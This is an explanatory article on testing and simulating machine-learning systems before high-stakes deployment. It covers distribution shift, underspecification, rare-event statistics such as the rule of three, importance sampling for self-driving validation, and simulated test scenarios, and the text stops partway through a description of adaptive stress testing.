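# Testing and Simulating Machine-Learning Systems Before High-Stakes Deployment

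## Why is a good test score not enough?

Testing before deployment means finding out how a machine-learning system will behave before people depend on it. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so nobody can predict what it will do in a given case just by reading the code. Its builders have to run it and watch. When the system drives a car, picks out sick patients or gives the public medical advice, they test it on stored records, in simulators, on artificial patients and users, and in supervised trials in the real setting. Most of these methods use a substitute for real use, and how far the results apply to real use depends on how closely the substitute matches it.

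Stored records usually come first, since they are cheap and the builders already have them.

### What a held-out test measures

The builders start with past cases whose right answers are known, such as patients' records with the eventual diagnosis. Most of these become the training data, which a program uses to adjust the model until its answers come close to the recorded ones. The builders keep the rest as a held-out test set, because a large model can memorise its training cases, and a high score on memorised cases does not show how well it will do on new ones.

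A test score is the average loss over the held-out cases, where a loss function gives each answer a number (in the simplest case, 0 for right and 1 for wrong). If those cases are a random draw from the same source as the training data, the score estimates the expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y the right answer, f(X) the model's answer and ℓ the loss. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the result as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from that source. The contract guarantees nothing about any one patient or group, or about performance on data from a different source.

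Builders want to know the failure probability in use, which is the chance that the system fails on a case from the deployment distribution. That distribution is the mix of cases, people and conditions the system will meet. Engineers try to limit the mix by stating an operational domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, gives the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. But the car needs some way to detect fog, and if it uses a learned vision model, that model makes mistakes too. Even a system that stays inside its domain can meet a mix of cases quite unlike its test set.

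### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is tested on and the data it is used on. To see the basic kinds, suppose a hospital builds a model that flags emergency patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its held-out test set has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis. The model flags 90 of those 100 and also 90 of the 900 without sepsis. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 90%, and half of its 180 flags are correct.

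**The inputs change.** Suppose a sepsis model is 95% accurate on 800 test patients under 65 and 70% accurate on 200 older ones, so its overall accuracy is 90%. At a second hospital, with 200 younger patients and 800 older ones, the same model's accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, even though the signs of sepsis in each age group are the same.

An outcome can be more or less common in deployment than in the test data, which changes how many of a model's flags are correct. Suppose a model catches nine in ten patients with sepsis and wrongly flags one in ten of the rest, both in testing and at a walk-in clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis. For every 1,000 patients at the clinic, it will flag 9 with sepsis and 99 without. Its accuracy is still 90%, but only one flag in twelve is correct, so a nurse who responds to every flag will mostly be checking people without sepsis.

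**The relation between inputs and outcomes changes.** At one hospital, doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried, and 60% of the patients with an order have sepsis. Another hospital orders the test for everyone on arrival, and only 10% of those patients have sepsis. A model that learned at the first hospital to treat the order as a warning sign will raise false alarms at the second.

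Real shifts tend to occur together. For example, ordering the test for everyone also changes how often that input appears. Training makes some shifts more harmful. As the National Academies explain, learning methods reach a low overall error rate partly by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. The error rate then rises wherever those rare cases are more common, as when a model trained at a university hospital is used at one that mostly treats veterans or rural patients.

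### Coverage, weighting and fidelity

Real use can be divided into conditions, such as younger patients, older patients, night shifts or an unfamiliar scanner. If p is the share of use under each condition and f is the failure rate within it, the true failure probability is the sum of p × f over all conditions. A test yields a sum of the same form, but with its own shares, q, and its own measured failure rates, g. Apart from chance error in a small sample, the two sums can differ in three ways.

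A test has a coverage error when it omits a condition that occurs in use, so q is zero and g is undefined. For example, a held-out set of stop signs photographed on clear days yields no failure rate for stop signs in snow. A test has a weighting error when it includes all the conditions but in the wrong proportions, as with the two age groups above. It has a fidelity error when its version of a condition differs from the real one, so g differs from f. A typed summary with the symptoms in textbook order is a poor copy of what a frightened patient says, and simulated rain may affect a camera differently from real rain, an instance of the reality gap in driving simulators.

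Weighting errors are the easiest to repair. Anyone who knows the age mix at the second hospital can reweight the existing results by age and get 75% without a new test, but no calculation can make up for a condition that the test left out. Fidelity errors are even harder to notice, because the test still produces a definite number and only a comparison with real use can show that it is wrong.

### How 99% accuracy can hide near-total failure

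A model can be 99% accurate on a test and still be wrong about nine in ten of the dialysis patients in it. If 100 of 10,000 test cases are patients on dialysis, and the model fails on 90 of them and on 10 of the other 9,900, it makes only 100 errors in total.

More generally, if the overall error rate is e and a group makes up a share s of the test, the group's error rate can be as high as e/s, up to 100%. At 99% accuracy, the model could fail on a fifth of a group that makes up 5% of cases, or on every member of a group that makes up 1%. At a clinic where half of the patients are on dialysis, about 45% of the model's outputs would be wrong. Scoring the group separately would reveal the problem if the test set included enough of its members for a reliable estimate.

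An average also treats every error as equally bad. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) note that a car makes a much smaller mistake when it misclassifies a can in the street than when it misclassifies a pedestrian, yet an accuracy score counts each as one error. They argue that testers should deliberately write test cases for dangerous edge cases, as software engineers do, and rank failures by severity.

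### Models that tie on the test and then diverge

Suppose a hospital trains its sepsis model twice on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance details of training such as the model's starting values. Both versions score 90% on the held-out test, but one may rely on blood-test orders and the other on pulse and temperature. Both cues work at that hospital, so the test cannot distinguish the two models, even though they may behave very differently at the next hospital.

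D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many different models with equally good held-out performance. They distinguish it from cases where a misleading cue raises the score. One skin-cancer model, for instance, relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Since the ink helps on held-out data, we would expect every well-trained model to use it. With underspecification, a sounder model with the same score exists, but nothing in the procedure favors it over the others.

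To show this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They then ran all 50 through stress tests, which use deliberately hard, rare or shifted conditions. Some of these tests applied a corruption, such as pixelation, at its highest setting to the ordinary test photographs. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions.

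| Test | Mean accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The fall in the middle column is ordinary distribution shift. The last column gives the evidence for underspecification. Under pixelation, the models' scores spread more than twenty times as far as on the ordinary test. A model's ordinary score also did not predict its rank under corruption, since the confidence intervals for those correlations all included zero. The largest increases in spread come from very harsh corruptions, though. On ObjectNet, which is closer to what a camera might really see, the spread only about doubled. Even there, pairs of models disagreed on an average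 of 51% of the photographs, compared with 16% on the ordinary test.

The same paper describes a hospital experiment similar to the sepsis example. The team trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. The models had similar held-out scores, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two models that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, but the two sets of changes mostly affected different patients at different points in their stays.

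Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) later examined how much this matters for individual patients. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, they trained 1,500 medical image classifiers, 50 for each pairing of dataset and network design. In nearly every pairing, a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy among the 50. Yet the share of images on which the 50 did not all give the same diagnosis ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. An image counts even if only one model in 50 differs, so the 50% overstates how often two particular models would disagree. The paper suggests running several models and sending the cases where they disagree to a doctor. That would catch the unstable diagnoses, but it would miss the images that all 50 models misdiagnosed in the same way.

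Larger language models may be less sensitive to the random seed used in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, only the larger models' predictions grew more alike again. The models agreed less on infrequent words than on frequent ones, which is a little worrying if a system's dangerous cases are also rare.

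### When a higher score does carry over

Held-out scores are still useful. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of image models and found that those with higher held-out accuracy usually had higher accuracy on shifted data as well, often in a strikingly regular way. It also found exceptions, including a dataset of tissue images. The result is compatible with the seed experiments. A model that improves from 60% to 90% on held-out data will probably improve on shifted data too, but when 50 models all score 75.9%, their scores differ too little to predict which will do better there.

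More recent papers are less reassuring. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that the regular pattern can result from averaging over very mixed cases. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article about their work, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average there still looked good. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the problem partly to the popular benchmarks, which leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

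Small leads are especially weak evidence that one model is better than another. In the usual comparison of two models, the squared standard error shrinks as the test set grows. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add a term for each model's variation between random seeds, and these terms do not shrink. If each model varies by one percentage point, the standard error cannot fall below √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, however many cases the testers collect. A one-point lead is then weak evidence, and in the paper's simulations a lead had to exceed three points to give confidence. The estimate of seed variation comes from datasets of a few hundred cases, so it may be too high for large ones.

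A held-out score therefore seems useful for discarding weak models but not for choosing among strong ones. Medical tests of large language models suggest the same, although they compare different products rather than copies of one model trained with different seeds. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on diagnostic questions with and without their medical images. On questions from the journal JAMA, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 tied at about 84.8% with images, but without them Gemini fell to 74.9% and o3 only to 82.7%. On 175 other questions that clinicians had judged to need the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. Part of its score must therefore come from something other than reading images.

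Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 cases, each in a clean version and in one where the patient's story was altered, such as by making it noisy, emotional or out of order. The models were statistically tied on the clean cases. In one set of 40 cases, the altered story contradicted the laboratory results, for example because the patient denied any drinking. GPT-5, since superseded, reversed 27.3% of the judgements it had got right on the clean versions, DeepSeek reversed 5.9%, and a small Qwen model with extra medical training reversed 50%. These figures are rough because there were so few cases. A low reversal rate can also mislead. A compressed Qwen model reversed only 5.3%, but it picked out so little of the relevant information in noisy accounts that its consistency had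 very little value.

### What is under test, and to what end

All of these experiments test a model on its own, but patient outcomes also depend on the software, hardware and procedures around it. In the sepsis example, the model catches 90 of 100 sick patients, but if nurses act in time on only two-thirds of those flags, 60 patients benefit. At the walk-in clinic, where eleven of every twelve flags are false, nurses might respond to a smaller share, and testing the model on more held-out data would not reveal this. The National Academies call evaluation of the model alone learner-centric and evaluation of the whole system application-centric, and find that methods for application-centric evaluation lag further behind. Rostamzadeh and colleagues add that when several models work together, their errors can compound in patterns that testing each model separately will not detect.

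Testers also need to decide whether to look for failures or to estimate how often they happen. To find failures, they can look wherever they like, and a single bad case proves that a failure is possible and gives the builders something to fix. To estimate a rate, they need cases in the proportions of real use, or a known way to correct the proportions. The 27.3% that Shen and colleagues measured for GPT-5 is a rate within one kind of conversation, in which patients contradict their laboratory results. If 2% of real patients do this, and the rate held for them, such reversals would affect about 0.5% of all cases. If 20% do, the figure would be about 5.5%. Only data from clinics can establish the real share of such patients. But a random sample of ordinary patients, while it gives a fair estimate of common failures, may contain no examples of the rare failure that does the most harm.

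## How many tests show that failures are rare?

A random sample that contains no failures is still evidence that failures are rare, and the size of the sample determines how strong the evidence is. Suppose that each test is an independent draw from the deployment distribution and that the system fails on each one with probability p. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper limit, the tester finds the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

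(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a medical chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, its failure probability could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million conversations a day would include 1,000 dangerous answers.

Testers can apply the rule without knowing how the system works, which is a great advantage with learned models. But the tests must be independent draws from real use. Three hundred rewordings of each of ten questions also make 3,000 conversations, but they may reveal little more than the ten questions would.

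### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as one trial, the report calculates how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car's rate is no higher. The answer is 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

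The required distance is shortest if no one dies during testing. By the same method, a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for harder questions and for more common events.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
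| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% safer than people (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the car were only 5% safer than people, the last answer for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles.

Fleets have grown much larger since then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the total at 271 million by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. That total is just under RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not establish how Waymo's death rate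 compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if no deaths occur in those miles, and the human benchmark covers every kind of American road and vehicle, including motorcycles, while Waymo drives in a limited set of cities.

Ordinary crashes are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance. A difference of that size would be detectable within a few million miles, so driving on public roads can provide evidence about common crashes early in a deployment. But this evidence is available only after the cars are on the road, and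 a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths.

### Why an update can require new evidence

All of these calculations assume that the same system drove every mile. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A software update breaks this assumption. An update that teaches a car to brake earlier for cyclists might also make it brake for shadows on a motorway, and the miles driven before the update provide no evidence about whether it does.

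Suppose the new version has driven 20 million miles without a death. Applied to that version alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate. Engineers can count some of the earlier miles if they have good reason to think that the update left most of the driving unchanged. That may be reasonable for a small correction to one hand-written rule. It is harder to justify for a retrained neural network, since D'Amour and colleagues found that a new random seed alone can change many of a model's answers. If engineers can't count the earlier miles, even a fleet that drives 15 million miles a month would have to freeze its software for 18 months to reach 275 million.

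### What plain simulation costs

A simulator lets engineers run every new version through the same tests without endangering anyone. In the simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, they draw N situations at random from an assumed mix of traffic, run the system in each, and divide the number of failures by N. The standard error of that estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN).

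Since pN is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the simulation produces. A standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. For p = 0.00001, that is ten million runs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-in-a-billion failure probability, for which the same precision requires 100 billion runs. The second row of RAND's table follows the same arithmetic. A 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate.

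### Importance sampling

Almost all of those ten million runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in real use, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the difference.

1. Write down P(x), the assumed probability of each situation x in real use.
2. Choose a different distribution, Q(x), in which dangerous situations come up more often.
3. Draw N situations from Q and run the system in each.
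4. Give each failure the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), add up the weights, and divide by N.

As a formula, with F(x) equal to 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it does not:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ).

If a situation appears in the test 500 times as often as in deployment, each failure in that situation counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test distribution Q gives a nonzero probability to every situation in which the system can fail.

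Suppose a hazard, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, occurs in 1 run in 1,000. The system fails in 1% of these hazards and never otherwise, so its failure probability is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. Plain simulation would take ten million runs to produce about 100 failures, which gives an estimate with a standard error of about 10%. Suppose the engineers instead put the hazard into half of all runs and weight each hazard run by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for this. In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 hazards and 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.00001. The standard error is still about 10%, with one five-hundredth as many runs.

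The saving depends on the system never failing without the hazard. The example stipulates this, but the engineers would have seen only 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure. By the rule of three, those runs show only that the failure rate in ordinary driving is below 3 in 10,000, a limit 30 times higher than the estimate. The small standard error is justified only if the engineers have other grounds for believing that the system fails only when the hazard is present.

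### When the assumed hazard rate is wrong

Suppose that children actually run out in 3 runs in 1,000. The true failure probability is then 0.00003, but the simulation does not change. The engineers still put the hazard into half of the runs, see about 100 failures, and give each the weight 0.002 when the correct weight is 0.006. They get 0.00001 again, with a 95% interval of about 0.000008 to 0.000012. The estimate is too low by a factor of three, but the interval does not reflect this error because it measures only random sampling variation within the simulator. Two million runs would reduce the standard error to 1% of the estimate but would not correct the estimate.

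Reweighting the same 100 failures corrects this weighting error once the true rate is known, but hazard rates are often uncertain. If the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from ten hazards in 10,000 recorded trips, its relative standard error is about 1/√10, or 32%. Combining that with the simulation's 10% gives √(0.316² + 0.10²), or about 33%. Further simulation would barely reduce this combined error, while more recorded trips would reduce it a lot. A report of the result should therefore include the uncertainty in the hazard rate, or at least show how the result changes when the rate doubles or triples.

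### Cross-entropy and splitting

Q is easy to choose when there is one known hazard, but in traffic with many vehicles, engineers usually do not know which combinations of speed and position are dangerous. The ideal Q would contain only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but writing it down would require already knowing the failure probability that the tests are meant to estimate.

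The cross-entropy method approaches this ideal in rounds. It needs a continuous measure of danger, such as how close two cars come to colliding. As Corso and colleagues describe it, each round draws runs from the current Q, sorts them by danger, and treats the worst few percent as provisional failures. It then adjusts Q's parameters to make similar runs more likely, using the weights to favour those that are more probable in real traffic. The cutoff for a provisional failure becomes stricter each round until the provisional failures are real ones. The weighted runs then give the estimate in the usual way.

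Splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, one run in ten might come within two seconds of a collision, one in ten of those within one second, and so on through five stages to a crash. The failure probability would then be the product of the five stage probabilities, 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. At each stage the method copies the runs that got that far and varies them to produce new ones. If the runs were independent, about 4,500 per stage, or 22,500 in all, would give a standard error of 10% of the estimate. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the same precision takes more runs.

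Both methods estimate a probability, unlike adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failure.

### Missing a whole kind of failure

A search can find one kind of failure and miss another. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can then greatly underestimate the probability of failure while giving a small error estimate. The theorem concerns a quantity that follows a standard bell curve, with failures at both ends.

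Suppose the system fails when the quantity is above 4 or below −3. The first kind of failure has a probability of about 0.00003 and the second about 0.00135. An engineer who knows only about the first kind samples from a bell curve centred on 4. A value below −3 is seven standard deviations from that centre, so it comes up about once in a trillion runs. The estimate settles near 0.00003, which is 44 times too low. The method is still correct on average, because that one run in a trillion would carry a weight of about 500 million or more, but in practice no one will see that run.

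One precaution that takes little extra computation is to draw part of the sample from the ordinary distribution P, a method Corso and colleagues call defensive importance sampling. If a tenth of the runs come from P, no weight can exceed 10. In the bell-curve example, 20,000 runs would then include two or three of the overlooked failures on average, enough to alert the engineer. This works only because the overlooked failures are fairly common. If they had a probability of one in a million, the 2,000 runs from P would almost certainly miss them.

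Arief and colleagues propose a method that aims for a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate instead of an exact estimate. It trains a neural network to draw a boundary wide enough to enclose all the dangerous situations, then finds the most likely points in each part of the enclosed region and samples around them. If the network is poor, the boundary is too wide and the limit is too high, which is safer than a limit that is too low.

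The guarantee depends on the assumption that any situation more extreme than one that causes a failure will also cause a failure. This seems plausible when a car ahead brakes harder and harder, but less so for fog, because a camera might fail in moderate haze while thick fog makes the car stop safely. The method also takes P as given, so if the hazard rate is wrong by a factor of three, the certified limit can be too.

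### Two tests on simulated traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a highway scenario in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California with six vehicles, one of them the car under test. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers controlled the other five. The search could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of the imitated drivers. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The researchers compared the method with plain simulation for a car that relied mainly on lidar, a laser range sensor. The table gives dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

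| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The method helps with the rarer events but makes no real difference at 0.20 seconds. The paper reports an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times, but its comparison at equal run counts leaves out the 500,000 runs used in the search (100 rounds of 5,000). For this car, using those runs for plain simulation would have given a better estimate. The trade-off was better for a second, camera-based car, which was slower to simulate. The search for that car took only 20,000 runs, and the final 50,000 runs gave an estimate of 58.7 ± 18.2 dangerous runs per million at the strictest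 threshold, compared with 113 ± 46 from plain simulation.

The search also helped with diagnosis by finding dangerous scenarios in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it sped up by 20%. O'Kelly and colleagues note that such scenarios are worth finding even when the assumed traffic distribution is inaccurate, although the probability estimate is then less meaningful.

Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained a neural network to decide when one nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, that vehicle behaved as in recorded traffic, as did all the others throughout. Most moments on a highway are uneventful and would obscure the training signal, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones.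 To weight each crash, they divided the natural probability of the vehicles' moves at each time step by their probability in the test, then multiplied these ratios together.

In 400-metre tests on a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about 3 runs in 1,000 in the trained traffic and 1.6 in ten million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Reaching a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% took 190 million tests in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre drives, the reduction was about 940-fold. The agreement between the crash rates is a good but coarse check, because 234 million natural runs at 1.6 crashes per ten million contain only about 37.

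The researchers then put a real Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks and fed it virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. The comparison figures of 25 million and 21 million natural runs must be calculations, since nobody could drive a physical car that many times. The claimed 100,000-fold speed-up comes from dividing these figures by the actual numbers of runs. With so few runs, the estimate depends heavily on whether training found every important kind of crash. A variant trained on data from its own current behaviour underestimated the crash rate. The team could tell by comparing its estimate with the natural-traffic result, which testers of a safer car might not be able to obtain.

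Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the fast method agrees on average with their simulated natural traffic. The tests vary the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but leave out other factors such as weather. However large the speed-up, it doesn't show whether the simulated traffic crashes as often as real traffic does.

### Simulated crash rates against road data

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that few traffic simulators fitted to real driving produce crash rates of even the right order of magnitude. They trace the problem to the randomness in the simulated drivers. Their simulator predicts each vehicle's next acceleration and then adds a random deviation. Earlier models usually drew this deviation from a bell curve, but in recordings of real traffic, deviations beyond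 five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times more common than they would be under a bell curve.

When deviations followed a bell curve, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas the real rate of about 2 per million miles would give about 70. This is the same problem as the tripled hazard rate, on a far larger scale, and importance sampling would have reached the same wrong answer faster. Chen and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a distribution whose tails fall off much more slowly. Under it, the chance of a deviation larger than s is (1 + s/a)^(1/k), where a is positive and k is negative. The simulated rate for human drivers rose to 3.1 crashes per million miles. For automated vehicles it was 1.3, against a real range of 0.6 to 1.0.

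Neither result differs significantly from the road data, but the evidence is limited. Judging from the reported test statistic, the 3.1 for human drivers is based on only about four or five simulated crashes, so the simulator's true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 per million. The simulated drivers also came from German motorways, while the benchmark matches the US average for all roads. The study provides strong evidence that bell curves are wrong, but much weaker evidence that the new curve gives the right rate.

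Other recent papers check their simulators less thoroughly. *TeraSim* (2025) ran Autoware's planning software, with perfect information about its surroundings, through about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The paper presents this as validation of the simulator's crash-rate estimates, but it compares the figure with the rate for human drivers, not with Autoware's own crash rate on real roads. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares its simulated crashes with real ones and matches the mix of crash types more closely than competing methods. That helps make individual crashes realistic, but a simulator could have the right mix and still produce ten times too many crashes.

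Video-generating models have a similar problem with rare events. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave three models real scenes from half a second before an accident and had them generate what happened next. Two existing models produced a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, while one trained on accident videos did so in 86%. But that model also produced collisions in 8% of its continuations of ordinary, collision-free clips from the same video collection. American drivers have a reported crash only about once in 500,000 miles, so such a model cannot be used to estimate a crash rate, though it may help to compare the risks of two manoeuvres.

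## How are test scenarios generated?

Testers need scenarios both to estimate a system's failure rate and to look for failures. A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds, precisely enough to run as a test. Scenarios come from four main sources, each of which leaves out different things: experts who write them, recordings, algorithms that search for ones that make the system fail, and learned models that generate new ones.

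### Expert lists and parameter ranges

An expert usually starts with a type of situation, lists the quantities that can vary and gives each a range. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) describe a pedestrian crossing with five quantities: the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point, the pedestrian's speed (0 to 2 metres per second), the car's distance (about 26 to 44 metres) and the car's speed (about 8 to 14 metres per second). Together the ranges form a five-dimensional parameter space. If testers divide each range into b parts, they get b⁵ combinations, which is 32 for two parts and 100,000 for ten.

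These numbers set only the start of the scenario. If every simulated pedestrian then walks in a straight line, the tests won't cover people who stop, turn back or step into a sensor's blind spot. But if the pedestrian can make any of three moves at each of 50 time steps, there are 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) paths from every starting point, far too many to run.

Expert scenarios can draw on traffic rules and accident statistics, and *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes them as easier to interpret than other kinds. They are biased, however, because they contain only what somebody thought of. Language models can now do some of the writing. In *TrafficAlign* (2026), a language model writes descriptions in ordinary English, and a second program turns them into scripts that set the road, weather, time and road users in CARLA,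 a driving simulator. This makes long lists of scenarios easy to produce, but their content depends on what the language model tends to generate.

### Replaying and altering recorded drives

Recorded situations have the advantage of having really happened. In log replay, the simulator puts the system under test in the place of the car that made the recording and moves everyone else along their recorded paths. This works as long as the system drives much as the original car did. If the original car drove straight on but the new software brakes for a cyclist, the vehicle behind still follows its recorded path and hits the test car. Engineers learn nothing from that collision. They can avoid it with closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles respond to the test car, but those responses come from a model of drivers instead of the recording.

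Recorded images have a similar limit, since a camera records a street only from where the car was. To get around this, *CriticalScenes* (2026) builds editable three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded scenes and gives another vehicle a dangerous path through them. The researchers attempted 1,060 such interactions in 53 scenes. Their planner found a feasible path for 979, and 188 remained after selection, quality checks and visual inspection. Manoeuvres that take a vehicle far from what the cameras recorded are probably the hardest to render, so they may be scarce among the 188.

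The larger bias is that recordings contain few dangerous events. A traffic model trained to imitate the recordings also produces few, and testers who alter the recordings to add danger need a way to choose which changes to make.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

A search algorithm can generate test scenarios by controlling the surroundings of the system under test and earning a reward for causing a failure. But almost any system will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for the tested car to avoid it. If the reward depends only on whether a collision occurs, the algorithm earns as much for this swerve as for exposing a subtle error in the tested car's software, and the swerve is much easier to find.

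Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. At each time step t the simulation is in a state sₜ, and the search chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. A probability model gives the likelihood of that disturbance, p(xₜ | sₜ). If E is the set of states that count as failures and T is the step at which the run ends, the problem is:

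maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), subject to s_T being in E.

The search does not need to know how the simulator or the tested system works. It needs only three functions:

- **Initialize** returns the simulation to its starting state.
- **Step** applies one disturbance and moves the simulation forward. It returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the system came to one.
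- **IsTerminal** reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or because time ran out.

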